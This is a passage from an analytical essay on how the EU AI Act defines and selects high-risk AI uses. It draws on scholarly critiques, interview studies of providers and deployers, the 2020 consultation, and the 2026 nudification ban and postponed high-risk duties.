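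Gasiola and colleagues therefore recommend ranking harms instead of pricing them. A court already does this when it puts data protection above business freedom in a particular case, and the legislator did the same when it chose the uses in Annex III. Their position is fairly close to Gellert's view that risks to rights need a qualitative and evaluative approach, but they are more hopeful than he is that coarse scales, such as low to very high, can make the results comparable.

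### Paradoxes of risk and a severity-first method

Isabel Kusche, who approaches the Act from the sociology of risk, argued in 2024 that the problem goes beyond measurement because the Act tries to describe every possible harm from AI as harm to a fundamental right, which produces paradoxes.

One apparent legal paradox is that the Act treats fundamental rights both as a fixed standard for judging AI and as something AI may undermine. Kusche concedes that this is less paradoxical than it sounds, because rights are general principles and courts have always had to decide which restrictions are proportionate. Another is that people are supposed to trust AI systems because the systems respect their rights, yet they need that trust only because the systems may not. This doesn't seem very damaging, since people trust lifts because inspectors check them, and inspectors check them because lifts can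 fail. Kusche's better point is that employees evaluated by an AI system usually have no choice in the matter, whether or not they trust it.

Kusche's argument about values is the hardest to dismiss. With a nuclear power station, experts can estimate the chance of an accident and politicians can then decide whether to accept it, even if the two steps were never perfectly separate. When the thing at risk is itself a value, such as equality, deciding how large the risk is already involves deciding how much equality matters. Kusche finds none of the uses in Annex III implausible, but she sees no rule from which anyone could have derived them. Article 7 likewise requires the Commission to compare a new risk with existing ones but gives no method for doing so. Comparing 0.20 with 0.12 was easy only because the table put a lost interview and an inflated premium on the same invented scale.

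Gellert also thinks the choice of high-risk systems depends partly on the regulator's appetite for risk. Kusche is more pessimistic and expects decisions under the Act to reflect negotiations between interests of very unequal power rather than any estimate of risk.

Gasiola and colleagues accept that the choice of method is political, but think a method can still be compatible with rights. They read the Act as balancing interests in two steps. The first step weighs a system's potential harm to rights against the purpose it serves, which gives the expected risk without regulation. The second step weighs the reduction in risk that a rule would bring against the burden on providers, deployers and regulators. For the ranking tool, one would compare the danger of unfair rejection with the employer's interest in hiring efficiently, and then ask whether testing and human oversight would reduce the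 danger enough to justify the burden.

This reading seems to conflict with Ebers, who says that the Act ignores benefits, but both can be partly right. The legislator weighed purposes when it wrote the rules, for instance by allowing emotion recognition at work for medical or safety reasons. But a company whose product is on the list can't avoid the high-risk duties by showing that the product has large benefits.

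Gasiola and colleagues propose combining severity and probability by looking at severity first. Multiplying the two can make a catastrophic but very unlikely harm come out as a small risk. The Act does not seem to work that way. It bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places, with some exceptions, and the ban applies without any estimate of the chance of harm. In their view, Annex III likewise selects uses with severe effects, and Article 6(3) then exempts systems that are unlikely to cause them. Article 6(3) fits this reading only loosely, since its four conditions describe tasks rather than probabilities.

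The order of the steps affects which of the three systems count as high-risk. Multiplying the figures and treating anything above 0.10 as high-risk includes both the ranking tool and the pricing model. Discarding every system with a severity below 5 first leaves only the ranking tool, and nobody needs to estimate how often the pricing model does harm. This second result matches the Act, but it does not prove the list correct, because a cut-off of 3 would include the pricing model. Someone still has to decide whether an unfair premium is serious enough, and Kusche's argument applies to that decision as much as to the original list.

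Gasiola and colleagues warn that leaving such choices to companies invites "risk hacking", in which a provider or deployer picks whatever interpretation makes its system look safe. A company could report the probability of harm per decision instead of per year. It could also collect very little data, observe no harm and put the probability at zero. Where a probability is ambiguous, they propose requiring estimates under several interpretations, which would make a convenient choice easier to notice. They also note that the Commission had presented no specific method for calculating risk in its 2021 impact assessment or its later guidelines.

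Writing about the GDPR, Gellert had already argued that an organisation's method matters more than its definition of risk. The warning also weakens the case for a general test. Under the present list, risk hacking is mainly a danger where the Act relies on a company's own assessment, as in Articles 6(3) and 9. Under Cabral's test, the classification of every unlisted system would depend on such an assessment, so the test would need a fixed method and a regulator with time to check the results.

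## What interviews, consultations and amendments show about the risk categories

Companies and public bodies have already begun to classify their own systems, and two sets of interviews give some idea of how. The larger set comes from *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), which advises the EU and its member states on rights. Researchers held 38 interviews in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden between summer 2024 and early 2025. Eleven were with providers, ten with deployers and five with organisations that were both. The other twelve were with experts, such as academics and staff of human rights bodies.

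The researchers chose systems in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits, then struggled to find people willing to discuss them. The agency had to promise participants anonymity. The sample can't show how common any practice is. It may also make the field look more careful about rights than it is, since people who agree to talk to a rights agency are probably more careful than most.

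### How interviewees classified their systems

The researchers' first impression was that the systems they had chosen could be high-risk. Some interviewees agreed, some disagreed and some could not decide. In a few cases, people discussing the same system gave different answers, so at least one of them was wrong unless they had different uses in mind.

Some of their reasons had no basis in the Act. One interviewee thought a system was not high-risk because it processed no personal data, and another because safeguards had already ruled out any risks. Under the Act, providers must add safeguards because a system is high-risk, and adding them does not take it out of that category.

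Other interviewees relied on the Article 6(3) exemption. The provider of a tool that assesses young children's reading said the tool performed a narrow procedural task because it was a small part of a larger system. That is doubtful, since Annex III covers systems that evaluate learning outcomes, and judging a child's ability from data about the child looks like profiling, which rules out the exemption. By contrast, an interviewee whose organisation recommends jobs to jobseekers regarded every AI system used in recruitment as high-risk.

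Several people argued that their system was not high-risk because a human made the final decision. But one interviewee, who worked on software that helps officials assess social insurance claims, pointed out that an official might just press the button to accept the software's suggestion, in which case the software would in effect be making the decision.

A company can also avoid the high-risk rules by denying that its product is AI. One provider in the employment field thought its system fell outside the Act because it did not use deep learning, but admitted that the system still threatened people's rights. Another expected companies to say they only used regression, an older statistical technique that can be just as harmful.

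FRA also cites a 2023 study by appliedAI, a German organisation, of more than 100 AI systems used in businesses. It classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not classify the other 40%. The study predates the exemption, so the figures may be different now.

Uncertainty persisted into autumn 2025, when *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) reported on 15 interviews and a workshop with 15 participants. The researchers selected people from small and large companies and from civil society organisations to get a range of views, so the results can't be used to estimate percentages either. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned the study. The German AI Association supported it and gave the researchers access to its networks, which may have led to more complaints about the burden on companies.

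Even so, most of the companies liked the idea of matching duties to risk, but they complained that they could not tell which category their products belonged to. The head of research at Empion, a human resources company, said that risk depends so heavily on how people use a system that it is very difficult to determine in advance. The bank N26 and the software company SAP were still waiting for official guidance on classification.

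Some companies responded by avoiding high-risk products. Others described their products in ways that made the rules seem less likely to apply, and put off a definite classification until the law became clearer. This resembles the risk hacking that Gasiola and colleagues warn about, although Hacker and colleagues do not show that any company misclassified a product.

The exemption worried people in both studies. Three of the experts whom FRA interviewed feared that providers would interpret it too broadly. In the German study, an interviewee from a civil society organisation called it a loophole because nobody had clearly defined how much a system could contribute to a decision, such as a court's, before the system counted as high-risk. FRA wants the Commission to read the exemption narrowly and to consider deleting some of its conditions if providers abuse them. This position is predictable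 for a rights agency, but the disagreements among its interviewees support it.

### Which rights they considered

None of the providers or deployers that FRA interviewed assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They concentrated on data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks. Some also looked for bias, and FRA found more awareness of discrimination than in a similar study it published in 2020. However, one deployer in the employment field measured bias by gender and age but introduced no new processes or policies as a result.

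Interviewees raised privacy and bias but often overlooked the right most closely connected with their own work. Nobody in education mentioned the right to education, nobody in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence, nobody in employment mentioned the right to work, and nobody in public benefits mentioned the right to social security. In asylum, however, five of the six providers and deployers raised the right to an effective remedy, meaning a real chance to challenge a decision.

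Asylum also provides the clearest example of a missed risk. Some authorities use software to judge where applicants come from by their speech. One provider of such software saw no risk to the right to asylum, but later said that the evidence might influence the decision. An expert warned that if the software fails to recognise a dialect, officials will presume that the applicant is lying.

Part of the gap may be due to vocabulary. Several interviewees in education worried that a wrong score would misjudge a child's reading ability, which concerns the right to education even if nobody named it. The high-risk duties also did not yet apply, and no official assessment template existed, so the interviews describe a starting point rather than a failure to comply.

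Still, they fit Gellert's view that an organisation's method matters more than its definition of risk. The Act already defined risk, but these organisations lacked a procedure for finding it. One expert's company had developed such a procedure for its clients. The company first asks what a system does and where people will use it, then drops the irrelevant items from a list of questions about 50 fundamental rights. The interviews by Hacker and colleagues add little on this point because they dealt mainly with opinions of the Act.

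### The consultations before the 2021 proposal

The Commission also had little data on measured harm when it drew up its categories. Grozdanovski and De Cooman (2023), in *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights!*, examined the evidence it had gathered, mainly through a public consultation held between February and June 2020. The consultation, which followed a White Paper on the Commission's plans for regulating AI, had 60 questions and drew 1,216 responses from 49 countries.

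The Commission gave respondents the White Paper's definition of "high-risk" and asked whether they agreed with it, rather than asking them what the term should mean. About 263 agreed (22% of all respondents), 55 disagreed, and 767 gave no answer. Grozdanovski and De Cooman conclude that the Commission had largely settled on its approach beforehand and used the consultation to confirm it.

They also found that the Commission set aside some of the answers it received. In written comments, respondents generally preferred separate rules for each sector, but the Commission proposed one law for all sectors. The eventual list more closely matched respondents' answers about which uses worried them most. Those uses included recruitment tools, remote biometric identification and critical infrastructure, which all appear in Annex III. Respondents also named autonomous weapons, but the Act does not cover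 military uses.

Researchers cannot estimate probability from such answers, because a respondent can be afraid of recruitment software without knowing how often it treats applicants unfairly. To estimate that, a researcher would need to know how many people the software had assessed and how many of them it had treated unfairly.

The answers are somewhat more useful for judging severity, because how bad a harm is depends partly on what people value. But the respondents chose to take part, and 58% came from five countries, so their answers could not represent the views of the EU's population on severity either.

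The Commission also had sources such as a literature review, expert workshops and an external study. Grozdanovski and De Cooman found that, for software that assesses students, the Commission relied on three cases, which were a system for doctoral applications at the University of Texas and the grading algorithms used in Britain and Ireland in 2020. These cases prove that harm can occur, but not how often, since nobody had counted the systems that caused no harm. The two scholars could not obtain the external study or attend the closed workshops, so they may have missed better evidence, though this seems unlikely because the Commission itself described robust and representative evidence of harm from AI as scarce.

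Without figures behind it, Annex III cannot be read as a ranking of measured risks, but that does not make it unlawful or unreasonable. As Grozdanovski and De Cooman acknowledge, the EU's Court of Justice allows the institutions to act before the seriousness of a risk is fully apparent, and waiting for good statistics would have meant waiting for more people to suffer harm.

### The nudification ban and the postponed duties

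A list based on judgement needs updating when new harms appear. The EU's ban on "nudification" apps, which use AI to make sexual images of real people without their consent, is a first test of how long that takes. A new prohibition in Article 5 needs new legislation, unlike some additions to Annex III.

The ban followed an outcry in 2026 over sexualised images produced by Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). The Commission had already proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law to simplify the AI Act, and negotiators added the ban to it.

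| Date | Step | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus | – |
| March 2026 | Members of the European Parliament ask for a ban | About 4 months |
| 7 May 2026 | Parliament and Council reach a political agreement | 5½ months |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus enters into force | 8 months |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban starts to apply | 12½ months |

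The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) gives the date of the agreement. ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026) gives the dates of the proposal and entry into force, and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* gives the date of application.

The process took just over a year, or eight to nine months counting from Parliament's request. That is fast for EU legislation. The original AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force.

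The circumstances were unusually favourable, though, because a suitable bill was already under negotiation and legislators had to finish it before August 2026, when most of the high-risk duties would otherwise have started to apply. The harm was also easy to see and hard to defend. Michael McNamara, who helped lead the negotiations for Parliament, said in the European Parliament's *AI Act* that the apps humiliate and degrade people, overwhelmingly women. Legislators would probably take much longer to notice a similar harm in recruitment, because job applicants may never find out that software has unfairly marked them down.

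The delay before the ban also looks longer, at more than five and a half years, if we count from the 2021 proposal, when the legislator first dealt with the technology. That proposal covered deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos, but it only required people to disclose that the content was artificial. Such a label does little for a woman whose colleagues are passing round a fake nude picture of her.

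Even this ban leaves some risk assessment to companies. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), the ban covers systems sold for making such images and systems sold without reasonable safety measures to prevent them. The first part is easy to apply to an app that advertises undressing people, but under the second, the provider of a general image generator has to judge how likely misuse is and which measures would be reasonable.

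The Digital Omnibus also postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. Those for systems listed in Annex III will apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for AI in products covered by EU safety laws will apply from 2 August 2028. The official explanation, reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, is that the standards and other support companies need should be ready first.

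Companies in the study by Hacker and colleagues had asked for more time on the same grounds. One legal technology firm expected the technical standards only in August 2026, when the duties were due to start. Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil rights organisation, opposed a formal delay. He expected the authorities to be lenient at first anyway, and pointed out that a delay would prevent them from acting even against deliberate and very serious violations. His objection is strong, because lenient enforcement could have given honest companies time to adapt without protecting those breaking the rules deliberately.

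Because of the postponement, nobody can yet observe whether the high-risk category reduces harm, and the nudification ban is only days old. Measuring the effect may remain difficult after 2027. A researcher would have to compare harm before and after the duties began, and if most organisations resemble those FRA interviewed, few are keeping the records needed to do this.
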